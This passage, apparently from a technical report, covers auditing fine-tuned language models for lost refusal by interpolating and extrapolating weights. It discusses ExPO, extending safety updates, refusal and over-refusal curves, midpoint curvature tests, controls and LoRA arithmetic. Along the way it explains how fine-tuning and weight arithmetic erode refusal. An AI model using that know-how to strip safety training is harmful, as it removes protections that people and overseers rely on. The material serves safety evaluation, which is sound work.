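The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 33% and 47% for the model with the least safety data and 11% for the one with the most. Still, a test before fine-tuning would have found almost no difference between models that later behaved very differently. The experiment does not show that extrapolation would have ranked the models correctly, because the researchers used further training to expose the difference.

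They mapped harmful answers around the model with the most safety data, with one axis along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. The model was in a narrow region with few harmful answers, and fine-tuning on Alpaca moved it out of that region. A forward sweep is meant to find the same kind of boundary, so there is some reason to expect that a margin along τ can be meaningful.

### Extending changes that researchers wanted

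No published study appears to have tested extrapolation directly as a measure of lost refusal. Researchers have mostly used it to improve models by extending the intended effects of training.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, did this with a method called ExPO. They had noticed that averaging the weights from before and after preference training usually gives a model of intermediate quality. So they imagined that the trained model θ₁ was itself an average of its starting point θ₀ and a better model θ₂ that nobody had built:

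θ₁ = (1 − γ)θ₀ + γθ₂

Solving for the better model gives θ₂ = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀)/γ, which is the point on the line at α = 1/γ. If γ is 0.8, the better model is at α = 1.25.

This assumes that a better model exists on the line. To explain why one might, the researchers used a first-order approximation. Let Ω be a score for how well a model's answers match human preferences, and let ε be a small step past the trained model:

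Ω(θ₁ + ε(θ₁ − θ₀)) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + ε ∇Ω(θ₁) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

A small step past θ₁ improves the score if the score is still rising along the line there, as it would be if training had stopped short of the best point. This depends on the slope at θ₁, but the scores of two checkpoints give only the average slope between them. An auditor measuring refusal has the same problem, because a loss of 38 points between two checkpoints fits both a curve that is still falling steeply at α = 1 and one that levelled off at α = 0.7.

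ExPO raised the scores of all twelve public chat models it was tested on in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Their win rates, adjusted for answer length, rose by 0.3 to 4.5 points. The coefficient for each model, between 1.1 and 1.5, was chosen using a separate reward model. In a controlled experiment, ExPO raised the win rate of a model trained on only 20% of the preference data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of a model trained on all of it.

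The failures are more instructive for an audit. With 40% of the data, the gain was only 2 points, and a small step past the trained model made answers much longer without lasting improvement. The researchers suspect that the trained model had learned to give longer answers and that extrapolation amplified this change. The weight difference in an audit also includes changes in tone, length and format. A forward model amplifies all of them, so if it stops refusing, one of these changes may be the cause.

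ExPO also failed when the second model was not made by preference-training the first. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its instruction-tuned version made the answers worse. With two instruction-tuned models from different pretrained parents, the extrapolated model broke down. Two models trained separately from what was probably the same parent gave no benefit, even when one was better than the other. An auditor who mistakes a sibling model for the reference could therefore get a misleading result beyond α = 1, even if the curve between the two models looks sensible.

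### Extending a safety update

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, came closer to studying refusal by extrapolating the change made by safety training. Most of their experiments used a small transformer and an artificial language. Each input combined text with operations to perform on it, and certain combinations counted as unsafe. Safety training taught the model to answer the unsafe inputs with a "null" token, a simple stand-in for refusal. The researchers then built models at coefficients from 0 (the model before safety training) to 1.5.

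The results depended on the training method. When the model had been trained on examples of correct responses, extrapolating past 1 made jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around the safety training) less successful and barely affected performance on safe inputs. The same trend did not appear after DPO or after unlearning, which also trains the model away from the unwanted answers. An auditor should therefore not assume that extrapolating a safety update always makes a model safer.

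They also extrapolated a real model, moving the weights from pretrained Llama 2 7B (at 0) through its chat version (at 1) to 1.5. The model's internal activity for safe and unsafe requests moved steadily further apart. They did not measure how often these models refused, and a wider separation does not guarantee refusal.

Extending a safety update differs somewhat from backward extrapolation in an audit. The two would match only if fine-tuning had exactly reversed the safety training, which is very unlikely because fine-tuning also teaches the model a new task. The result suggests that refusal can keep strengthening beyond a trained safe model, but it does not suggest that this happens in the direction −τ.

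Perin and colleagues used a similar extension to protect models before fine-tuning. They extended only the few strongest directions of the safety update in each weight matrix, multiplying that part by 2.25. In the model with the most safety data, this reduced harmful answers from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on Dolly, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. But in the model with the least safety data, it raised harmful answers from 69% to 81% after training meant to make the model completely obedient. Results could also vary greatly between runs. With the better-trained model, three runs of the same obedience training gave harmful answer rates of 12%, 38% and 77%.

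### A refusal curve that continues past 1

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) published the most detailed figures on refusal in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They wanted models to refuse more requests on chosen topics, such as crime or medical advice. For each topic, they trained one copy of a model to refuse and another to comply, subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's, and added a multiple of the difference to the original model. Their method restricts the change to the small share of weights that seem most involved in refusal. For comparison, they also tested an unrestricted version, which used LoRA on every linear layer, and reported its results at several strengths.

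These are the unrestricted version's results for the medical topic in Gemma-3-4B-IT, on 500 requests the model was supposed to refuse and 500 general harmless ones. The values beside them lie on straight lines drawn through the results at strengths 0 and 1.

| Strength | Medical requests refused | Line in rates | Line in log-odds | Harmless requests refused | Line in rates | Line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
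| 0 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 25.9% | 17.2% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1.5 | 89.0% | 68.5% | 79.4% | 40.2% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 89.2% | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| 2.5 | 99.8% | 111.1% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 9.9% | 61.3% |

The log-odds line is closer to the measured rates than the line in rates at every strength, but it misses the jump in over-refusal. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.2% at strength 1 to 40.2% at strength 1.5, where the log-odds line gives only 12.7%. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, because the 95% interval around the predicted rate runs from about 5% to 27%. Testing past strength 1 therefore revealed the size of an increase that the results at 0 and 1 could not.

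The extrapolation mostly revealed a loss of discrimination. The signal-detection score d′, which measures how well refusals separate the two sets of requests, rises from 0.97 at strength 0 to 1.66 at strength 1, then falls to 1.09 at strength 2. An auditor who tested only the medical requests would see refusal improve all the way to strength 2. Backward extrapolation in an audit could produce the same false impression.

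A score can look linear between two models and still bend just beyond them, so a check at the midpoint would not always have identified the better line for extrapolation. For the crime topic, the model refused 34.8% of the targeted requests originally and 83.6% at strength 1. At strength 0.5 it refused 59.4%, closer to the 59.2% on the line in rates than to the 62.3% on the log-odds line. At strength 1.5, however, it refused 96.0%, while the log-odds line gives 94.0% and the line in rates gives an impossible 108%.

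Over-refusal also jumped at different strengths for different topics. For crime, it rose from 7.8% to 42.0% between strengths 1.5 and 2, and for hate speech, it rose from 4.2% to 23.8% between 2 and 2.5. The researchers report that restricting the change to particular layers made the curve smoother, so its shape probably depends on which weights are changed. All the results come from a single random seed.

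In these sweeps, the model at strength 1 is the original plus the difference between two other models. Nobody trained it directly, whereas fine-tuning produced the model at α = 1 in an audit.

### Does α = 2 resemble twice as much training?

Forward extrapolation would be especially useful if it previewed what further fine-tuning would do. It often does for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's path during this training. R² was typically near 0.8, where 1 means a perfectly straight path. For supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model, it was typically only about 0.4.

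Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, used this regularity to skip most of the training. Extending a plain straight line through two early checkpoints, using 15–20% of the training compute, gave three models that scored 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training. Keeping only the main direction of change in each weight matrix gave slightly better scores than the plain line for all three models, apparently because it removed noise that extrapolation would otherwise magnify.

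They also tried fitting curves instead of straight lines to how far the weights had moved. Extrapolated from 75 observed steps to step 300, a straight line produced a model that scored 70.1%, while a polynomial produced one that scored 0.2%. An auditor who fits a flexible curve to refusal rates between α = 0 and α = 1 and reads off the value at α = 2 runs a similar risk. This curve describes refusal rates rather than weight movement, but it too can fit every measured point and still be badly wrong outside their range.

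These successes concern mathematical ability, and most of the fine-tuning that auditors will examine is supervised. With an R² near 0.4, the weights seldom keep moving in a straight line, so the model at α = 2 may be quite unlike the one that twice as much training would produce. A developer who saved intermediate checkpoints can check this by, for example, treating the model after 100 steps as α = 1, extrapolating to α = 2, and comparing the extrapolated model's refusal with that of the real model after 200 steps. Cao and colleagues tested their LoRA models at these two points, among others, so the material for this comparison already exists.

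### Searching for rare behaviour

A forward model can also help an auditor find rare failures in the fine-tuned model. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, while the model at α = 1.5 does so once in 100. In 500 attempts, the fine-tuned model has a 95% chance of giving no harmful answers, but the forward model should give about five. The auditor can then sample thousands of answers from the fine-tuned model to the requests that produced them.

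This is probably the soundest use of extrapolation in an audit, because it does not depend on the shape of the curve. The auditor uses the forward model only to decide what to test, and takes the evidence from the fine-tuned model that people will use. If repeated sampling never produces a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, the auditor has no new failure to report. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a related technique that makes rare behaviours more frequent by exaggerating the difference between two models' output probabilities instead of their weights.

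The forward model still must not be too far beyond the checkpoints. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) looked for hidden behaviours by briefly training models to show them. Changing 3–25% of the parameters brought out the behaviour more readily in models that already had it than in matched models that did not. Changing too many parameters removed this difference. Extrapolation could fail in the same way if even a model with no particular weakness starts to comply when extrapolated far enough.

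### Controls

When a forward model stops refusing, the cause could be the particular direction of τ, the size of the change, or a general breakdown. To find out which, the auditor needs a separate control for each.

The first control is a random change of the same size. For each layer ℓ, the auditor draws a set of random numbers g_ℓ and rescales it to match the fine-tuning change:

r_ℓ = ‖τ_ℓ‖ g_ℓ / ‖g_ℓ‖

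To test a margin beyond the fine-tuned model, the auditor should start the random change from that model, comparing θ_ft + (α − 1)τ with θ_ft + (α − 1)r at the same coefficients. If the model stops refusing at α = 1.3 in both cases, the fine-tuned model is fragile in general. If it stops refusing only along τ, the direction of τ matters. The auditor needs several random draws because any one may be unusual. For a LoRA model, the auditor should also try random changes of the same rank, since a change concentrated in 16 directions may affect a layer differently from one spread over thousands.

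A random change is a rather weak comparison because training almost never moves weights at random. A better comparison is a harmless fine-tune of the same reference model, with its weight difference rescaled to the size of τ. If a model trained on cookery questions loses refusal at the same distance, the loss is probably not specific to the audited dataset.

A harmless fine-tune can also weaken refusal. In one set of 40 such LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, 22 ended with weakened refusal and 18 kept it. The auditor therefore needs several harmless fine-tunes for comparison, and must choose them before seeing their refusal rates. Keeping only the ones that preserved refusal would make the audited model look unusually bad.

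As a control for their method, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the training with the same data and settings, but changed the weights that seemed least involved in refusal instead of those that seemed most involved. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused 42.2% of crime requests. It refused 65.0% after the control edit and 83.6% after the real one, so more than half of the increase did not depend on choosing the right weights.

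The auditor also has to repeat the coherence check at every coefficient, because extrapolation can make a model's text incoherent. When Perin and colleagues extended the whole safety update instead of only its strongest directions, the model still gave curt refusals such as "No" at double strength, but produced meaningless text at 2.25 times. One version of Mistral 7B produced nonsense even when they extended only the strongest directions that far, so they had to use a smaller extension.

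Quality can decline well before the text becomes unreadable. In their Llama 2 model with the most safety data, average helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5 at the strength they chose for their defence, although the answers were still readable. The auditor should therefore also run a short test of ordinary ability and decide beforehand how much decline is acceptable.

If a model becomes incoherent before it stops refusing, the auditor has only a lower bound on its margin. For example, if the model refuses up to α = 2 but produces nonsense at α = 2.2, the auditor should report that refusal lasted at least to α = 2 and leave the models beyond that point out of the refusal curve.

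## Testing where linearity fails

An auditor can extrapolate to α = 1.5 with more confidence after checking how the models behave between 0 and 1. People who call a well-behaved line "linear" may be making any of four different claims.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Loss stays low along the line | No interpolated model predicts ordinary text much worse than the two checkpoints do |
| Outputs are linear in the weights | The model's raw score for each token changes in equal steps |
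| The refusal score is linear in α | The chosen score, such as the log-odds of a refusal, changes in equal steps |
| Effects add up | Adding two weight differences changes the score by the sum of their separate effects |

Predicting an extrapolated model's refusal score from the two checkpoints requires the score to be linear in α. Most published evidence is about low loss, which doesn't imply any of the other three claims. A classifier's error can stay at zero along a whole line while its raw scores rise and fall, because the right answer only has to score highest. Ordinary text also contains few refusals, so a model can stop refusing with little effect on its loss there. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen2.5-7B, whose safety collapsed while its other abilities held up.

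Even if a language model's outputs changed linearly, its refusal rate would not. The model turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If every logit changes linearly, the logarithm of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities also changes linearly, but the probabilities change nonlinearly.

### Linear mode connectivity

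*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) introduced "linear mode connectivity", now the usual term for low loss along the line between two models. The researchers trained two copies of an image classifier from the same weights, each with the data in a different random order, and tested 30 evenly spaced models on the line between the trained copies. They defined the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of its two ends. They counted two models as linearly mode connected if the barrier was close to zero, allowing up to 2 percentage points for noise.

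When the copies split at the start of training, all but the smallest network had a large barrier, and models on the line did no better than random guessing. The barrier disappeared if the copies shared some early training. For ResNet-20, a small image network, the first 3% was enough, while the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. A fine-tuned model shares all of its reference model's training, so an auditor can reasonably expect a low barrier. However, the experiment compared two copies that had both been trained further after the split, while an audit compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from.

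Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained parent can still have a barrier between them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, differing only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Some copies relied on a shortcut, tending to answer yes whenever the sentences shared the same words, so they would accept that "the dog scared the cat" implies "the cat scared the dog". Others handled such cases much better.

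Copies with the same strategy were connected, but barriers separated the two groups, even when the researchers measured loss on ordinary test sentences. A barrier can therefore be a sign that two models solve a task differently. Ordinary text hardly tests refusal, so the absence of a barrier on such text is weak evidence about refusal.

Frankle and colleagues' definition of a barrier works well when the two models have similar error. If the losses at the two ends are 2 and 8 and the loss rises evenly between them, their formula gives a barrier of 8 − 5 = 3, although no model on the line has a loss above 8. Juneja and colleagues instead subtract the straight line between the two end losses, which gives zero here. An auditor should use this second definition, because fine-tuning often changes a model's loss on ordinary text.

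### Later evidence from language models

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity usually appears when models share early training or when researchers first align the models' internal units. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* extended alignment to the symmetries of transformers, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tested it on independently trained language models. For an auditor, a low barrier after alignment is therefore weaker evidence of a shared history than the 2019 results might suggest.

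Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, interpolated between pretrained language models and their post-trained versions. They did the same with smaller "student" models that they had distilled (trained to imitate the originals). They found no sharp loss barrier in either case. Loss on general text rose toward the post-trained end, as they expected, because that text resembles pretraining data. Accuracy on generated answers also changed smoothly, but they did not measure refusal.

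Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics in six ways, then interpolated between the resulting models. Several pairs appeared to share a basin, but there was a sharp barrier between the model trained with DPO and one trained with RIFT, which weights examples by reward. They report losses on the correct final answer of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 along that line.

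These figures are weak evidence of a barrier, because 8.64 is the loss of the DPO model itself. The quoted values show the loss climbing toward that endpoint, but not rising above both ends. An auditor who relied on this loss would have ranked the DPO model worst, although it was the most accurate of the six. It solved 93.5% of the problems in a school mathematics test, compared with 87–88% for the others. The DPO model tends to write much longer solutions, while the loss measured how probable the final answer was immediately after the question.

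### The tangent space

If a model's outputs were linear in its weights near the reference, they would follow a first-order approximation:

output(θ_ref + ατ) ≈ output(θ_ref) + α τ · ∇output(θ_ref)

Here ∇output(θ_ref) contains the rate at which the output changes with each weight at the reference. The approximation treats the output as a linear function of the weights, as a tangent line approximates a curve near one point. Some researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning stays within the region where this approximation holds.

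In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They fine-tuned it on eight image classification tasks and added the eight weight differences both to the real network and to its tangent approximation, choosing the best coefficient for each. With the smallest version of CLIP, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4% in the real network but only to 57.1% in the approximation. The approximation captured a little over a third of the improvement.

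They proposed a different explanation, which they call weight disentanglement. With several weight differences τ_t, the output splits into separate parts:

output(x; θ₀ + Σ α_tτ_t) = g₀(x) + Σ g_t(x; α_tτ_t)

Each part g_t is zero for inputs outside task t, so adding one task's weight difference doesn't affect the other tasks. The parts add up, but each can be nonlinear in its own coefficient. In CLIP, interference between tasks was low near the original weights and grew when both coefficients went above 1.

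Refusal fits this scheme poorly, because a harmful medical question is an input for both medical training and safety training. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) found that the effects of rescaling different safety-related parts of a model were not additive. In LLaMA3, two edits together raised the lower of two reported safety rates from 63% to 98%, but adding a third reduced it to 49%. In Mistral, adding the third edit raised the rate from 73% to 85%.

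In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained separate LoRA versions of Qwen 3.5 models for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. The average barrier between pairs of versions stayed below 0.35, even after five times the training needed to minimise validation loss. However, a simple average of all five versions of the 4B model refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests. Merging them with TIES, a method that first removes small and conflicting changes, raised refusal to as much as 68.5%.

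This shows that a fairly low barrier is compatible with very little refusal. It is not clear evidence that the safety effects failed to add up, because simple averaging reduces the safety version's weight change to a fifth of its full strength. Both this dilution and interference could have lowered the refusal rate.

### The midpoint test

An auditor can check the refusal score directly. Let f(α) be the score S of the model θ_ref + ατ. A second-order expansion around the reference gives:

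f(α) ≈ f(0) + aα + ½bα²

The slope is a = ∇S(θ_ref) · τ. The curvature is b = τᵀHτ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of S at the reference. H is far too large to compute for a language model, but testing one model halfway between the checkpoints provides an estimate of b. Substituting α = 1 and α = 0.5 into the expansion makes the slope cancel:

D = f(0) + f(1) − 2f(0.5) ≈ b/4

If the score is linear, D is zero. If the score follows the quadratic, a straight line through the two checkpoints differs from the true score by 2Dα(α − 1).

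| α | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score minus straight line | 4D | 1.5D | −0.5D | 1.5D | 4D | 12D |

The error at α = 2 is eight times the error at the midpoint, and beyond that it grows roughly as α². Under the same assumption, a tangent drawn at the reference has an error of exactly 2Dα².

The two-parameter model from the first section, whose output is the product of its parameters, follows these formulas exactly. Its outputs at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 give a D of −0.12, so the formula predicts an error of −0.18 at α = 1.5, which matches the earlier table.

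Similar products occur throughout a language model, because moving along the line changes both a layer's weights and the inputs it receives from earlier layers. Wang and colleagues found that this product term was negligible compared with the linear terms in the reinforcement learning runs they studied. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also followed nearly straight paths over training, with R² typically near 0.8. Because these results come from reinforcement learning, someone auditing a supervised fine-tune still has to run the test.

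### How much a midpoint can show

A small D is weak evidence of linearity if its standard error is large. Suppose again that the reference refuses 98% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model 60%, and that the model halfway between them refuses 90%. In log-odds, D is −0.10, close to the zero expected for a straight line. But with 500 independent prompts for each model, the standard error of D is 0.45, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.97 to 0.78.

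Extrapolation multiplies that uncertainty. The 95% interval for the refusal rate at α = 2 was about 2% to 9% under the straight-line assumption, but it widens to 0.1% to 43% if the auditor fits the quadratic through all three results. A score based on token probabilities is usually less noisy. The auditor can calculate D separately for each prompt and average the results, which also shows whether the score curves upward for some prompts and downward for others.

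D can also be zero for a curve that is far from straight. To catch this, the auditor can add models at α = 0.25 and 0.75 and repeat the calculation on each half of the line. If the curve is quadratic, each half should give D/4. These refusal rates are invented.

| Refusal falls | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | D, whole line | D, first half | D, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
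| Evenly | 98% | 88% | 78% | 68% | 58% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steadily faster | 98% | 95.5% | 88% | 75.5% | 58% | −20 | −5 | −5 |
| Late | 98% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 58% | −38 | −1 | −25 |
| Around the middle | 98% | 96% | 78% | 60% | 58% | 0 | −16 | 16 |

If we checked only the midpoint, we would wrongly judge the last curve to be straight. Juneja and colleagues use a similar idea in their "convexity gap", which is the largest barrier on any part of the line.

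Even measurements at quarter points can miss changes near the ends. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) interpolated between independently trained image classifiers after aligning their units. In the widest networks for which they report average gains, accuracy rose by about 0.18 percentage points a tenth of the way from either end, then fell toward the middle. The effect is tiny, and fine-tuned language models may not show it, but a curve fitted through the ends and the midpoint would have wrongly predicted a fall near the ends.

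### Thresholds in generated text

A smooth change inside a model can change its answers suddenly, because with greedy decoding a tiny change in probabilities can switch the first token. If the logit of a refusal opening leads by 6 at the reference model and trails by 2 at the fine-tuned model, and the gap changes linearly with α, the opening switches at α = 0.75. The early tokens may then determine much of the rest of the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) links the loss of safety in reasoning models to the first token they generate.

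In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) interpolated between the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which answers directly, and the Thinking version, which reasons at length first. They averaged the results over five mathematics tests.

| Coefficient | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 81.0% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
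| Answers that use thinking | 0% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy changes gradually, while thinking goes from absent to universal between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers concluded that the two models were linearly mode connected because the cosine similarity of their weights was above 0.99 in every layer. But linear mode connectivity depends on the loss of the models between them, which cosine similarity does not measure.

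The switch also happened at different coefficients for different questions. At the midpoint between a second pair of models, thinking appeared in 71% of answers on a school mathematics test, 13% on a harder test and none on two competition tests.

Refusal could behave in the same way. If each harmful request has its own switching point, the refusal rate at α is the share of requests whose switching point lies beyond α. When these points are close together, the refusal rate drops sharply even if every logit changes evenly, so a sharp drop does not prove that anything inside the model changed abruptly. This clustering may help explain the sharp edge of a safety basin.

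### Normalisation layers

Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal activity to a standard size, which is not a linear operation. Suppose a vector inside the model is (1, 3α), so that it is (1, 0) at the reference and (1, 3) at the fine-tuned model, and the next layer first divides it by its length. The second entry then becomes 0 at α = 0, 0.83 at 0.5, 0.95 at 1 and 0.99 at 2. A straight line through the two checkpoints predicts 1.90 at α = 2, although the entry can never exceed 1. The quadratic through the first three points predicts −0.96, which is even further off. A large D is therefore a good sign that the straight line is unreliable, but using D to correct the line can make the prediction worse.

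Normalisation has also affected the evidence on connectivity. Kiss and colleagues write that an early alignment method removed barriers only in very wide networks with layer normalisation, and that later work extended the result to batch normalisation. Batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, which may need to be recalculated for an interpolated model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many apparent failures of connectivity to correctable statistical artefacts of this general kind. Most language models calculate the normalisation scale afresh for each input, so an auditor usually has no stored averages to correct.

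### Large updates

Because b = τᵀHτ, doubling τ doubles the slope but quadruples the curvature. Linearity is therefore likely to fail after a smaller change in α when a fine-tune has moved the weights further.

In *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect of the weight difference's size in image classifiers. They shrank a weight difference from a norm of 11.72 to 1.56 without changing its direction. When they varied the coefficient again, accuracy changed much less than before. However, the shrunken difference covers only the first 13% of the original line, so the experiment shows that this stretch is flatter, as expected from the expansion.

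They also trained models with a penalty for moving far from their starting weights, which raised the share of coefficients that gave accuracy within 1 point of the best from 44% to 91%. Most of this increase seems to come from the updates being smaller, since the researchers found no consistent change in how much the updates' directions interfered with earlier tasks. No comparable measurement exists for refusal in language models, but the barriers that Kozodoi and colleagues measured also grew with longer training.

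More intense training changes the direction of the weight difference as well as its size. When Nikolich and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, the norm of the update about tripled, and its cosine similarity with the original update was about 0.55. An auditor therefore can't treat a run with a higher learning rate as the same fine-tune at a larger α.

Pushing a model too far toward refusal can also make it refuse less. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) strengthened refusal in two Qwen3 models by altering their internal activity. Refusal of unsafe requests peaked at a strength of 0.3–0.5 and fell almost to zero at higher strengths, probably because the models' internal representations broke down. The experiment did not change the weights, so it is only an analogy for backward extrapolation, but it is a good reason to extrapolate backward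 in small steps.

### Averaging LoRA factors

Some apparent curvature is an arithmetic mistake. Averaging LoRA's factors, B and A, is not the same as averaging the products BA. Suppose one adapter has B = 2 and A = 3, and another has B = 4 and A = 5. Their products are 6 and 20, which average 13. The averaged factors are 3 and 4, which multiply to 12. In general, interpolating the factors gives:

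B(α)A(α) = (1 − α)B₁A₁ + αB₂A₂ − α(1 − α)(B₂ − B₁)(A₂ − A₁)

The last term is unrelated to the model's behaviour. In this example, it is −1 at the midpoint and +8 at α = 2, so the factors give 42 there, while the line through the products gives 34.

The mistake can be much worse, because different factors can have the same product. An adapter with factors 2 and 3 makes the same change as one with factors −2 and −3, but averaging the factors gives zero for both. An auditor who interpolated the factors would therefore see the change disappear at the midpoint, even though the two models are identical.

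A similar problem arises with a single adapter. Multiplying both B and A by α changes the weights by α²BA, so α = 0.5 applies a quarter of the fine-tuning change and α = 2 applies four times as much. The auditor should scale only the product BA and, when interpolating between two adapters, calculate both products first. Nikolich and colleagues compared products for this reason. Two of their runs that differed only in random seed had nearly unrelated weight changes, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, but the loss at the midpoint between them rose by only 0.004.

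### When to stop extrapolating

The auditor can use the tests between α = 0 and α = 1 to decide what to do beyond them.

| Result | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|
| The models built at 0 and 1 do not match the checkpoints | Stop and correct the arithmetic |
| Loss on ordinary text rises well above the line between the two ends, or answers become incoherent | Rule out extrapolation unless a correctable cause explains it |
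| The score curves, and each half of the line gives about D/4 | Extrapolate over a shorter range |
| The two halves give very different results | Make no numerical predictions, and test forward models in small steps |
| The refusal rate jumps but the token-probability score changes evenly | Extrapolate the token-probability score instead of the rate |
| Separate weight differences do not add up | Keep τ whole, and do not divide the lost refusal between its parts |

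Once the arithmetic is right, the most serious remaining failure is a large barrier between a parent and its fine-tuned child. Models on the line between them should normally work. If they don't, the checkpoints may be unrelated, their units may be in different orders, or the update may be too large for this method. Testing a model beyond α = 1 would then provide little evidence about refusal, even if the model produced readable text.

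Steady curvature only limits how far the auditor can trust a straight-line prediction. If the largest acceptable error is T, in the same units as the score, the prediction is usable up to:

α_max = ½[1 + √(1 + 2T/|D|)]

In the earlier example, an acceptable error of 0.5 in log-odds and a D of −0.10 give a limit of about 2.2. But D could plausibly be −0.97, which reduces the limit to 1.2. The auditor should use the value of D furthest from zero within the interval. This limit still assumes that the curve stays quadratic, and the jump in over-refusal that Kasliwal and colleagues reported just past strength 1 shows how quickly a gentle curve can change.

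The limit applies only to predictions, but models that the auditor builds and tests have other limits. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated weights from the first 300 steps of reinforcement learning, mathematical accuracy peaked at around step 900, or α = 3, and then declined.

If the curve bends in one place, the auditor can use a piecewise sweep, fitting a separate straight line on each side of the bend and using only the second line to plan tests beyond α = 1. If the developer saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, the auditor can follow the training path more closely by interpolating from each checkpoint to the next. Wei and colleagues note that two checkpoints give only the total displacement, whereas a series also shows how it developed. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) uses a related method for small language models, adding a trainable bend to a straight path that still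 had a barrier.

A layer-by-layer sweep helps locate the cause of the curvature. The auditor changes one group of layers along τ while keeping the rest at the reference, then repeats this for the other groups. The changes that Nikolich and colleagues studied varied with depth, and one training method differed most from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in the last five layers. A sweep over all layers at once could not show whether such a group caused a drop in refusal.

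The results are easy to interpret only if the groups of layers act independently. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are 4 for the reference model, 3 after changing only the first half of the layers, and 2 after changing only the second half. If the effects added up, changing both halves would give 1. If the fine-tuned model's log-odds are −1 instead, 2 of the 5 points lost come from the interaction between the halves, and the auditor can't assign them to either half.

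## Estimating lost safety from the weight difference itself

Interpolation and extrapolation both require the auditor to run models on harmful requests. Some researchers have tried to estimate lost safety directly from the weights instead. If they know which direction in weight space makes a model safer, they can calculate how far fine-tuning moved the model in the opposite direction. This calculation takes little compute and needs no judge, but it measures lost refusal only if such a direction exists and fine-tuning weakens refusal by moving the model against it.

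### Measuring movement against a safety vector

The auditor first needs a safety vector, δ_safe, which is the weights of a safer model minus those of a less safe counterpart. Researchers have used several pairs of models:

- a chat model and its pretrained parent
- a safety-trained model and a copy deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests
- a model with extra safety training and the same model without it

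The auditor then writes the fine-tuning change as:

τ = t − λδ_safe

Here t is the change that the new task required, and λ is how much of the safety vector fine-tuning removed. λ is 0 if fine-tuning removed none of it, and 1 if fine-tuning moved the model back by the vector's whole length.

The auditor knows τ and δ_safe but not t or λ. A common way to settle such a problem is least squares, which here means choosing the λ that leaves the smallest task change. Since t = τ + λδ_safe, its squared length is:

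‖τ + λδ_safe‖² = ‖τ‖² + 2λ⟨τ, δ_safe⟩ + λ²‖δ_safe‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the estimate:

λ̂ = −⟨τ, δ_safe⟩ / ‖δ_safe‖²

Suppose a model has two weights and δ_safe = (3, 4), so ‖δ_safe‖² = 25. Learning the task changed the weights by (4, −3), and fine-tuning also removed 0.4 of the safety vector. The auditor sees only the total change, τ = (4, −3) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (2.8, −4.6). The inner product of τ and δ_safe is 8.4 − 18.4 = −10, so λ̂ = −(−10)/25 = 0.4, the fraction that was removed.

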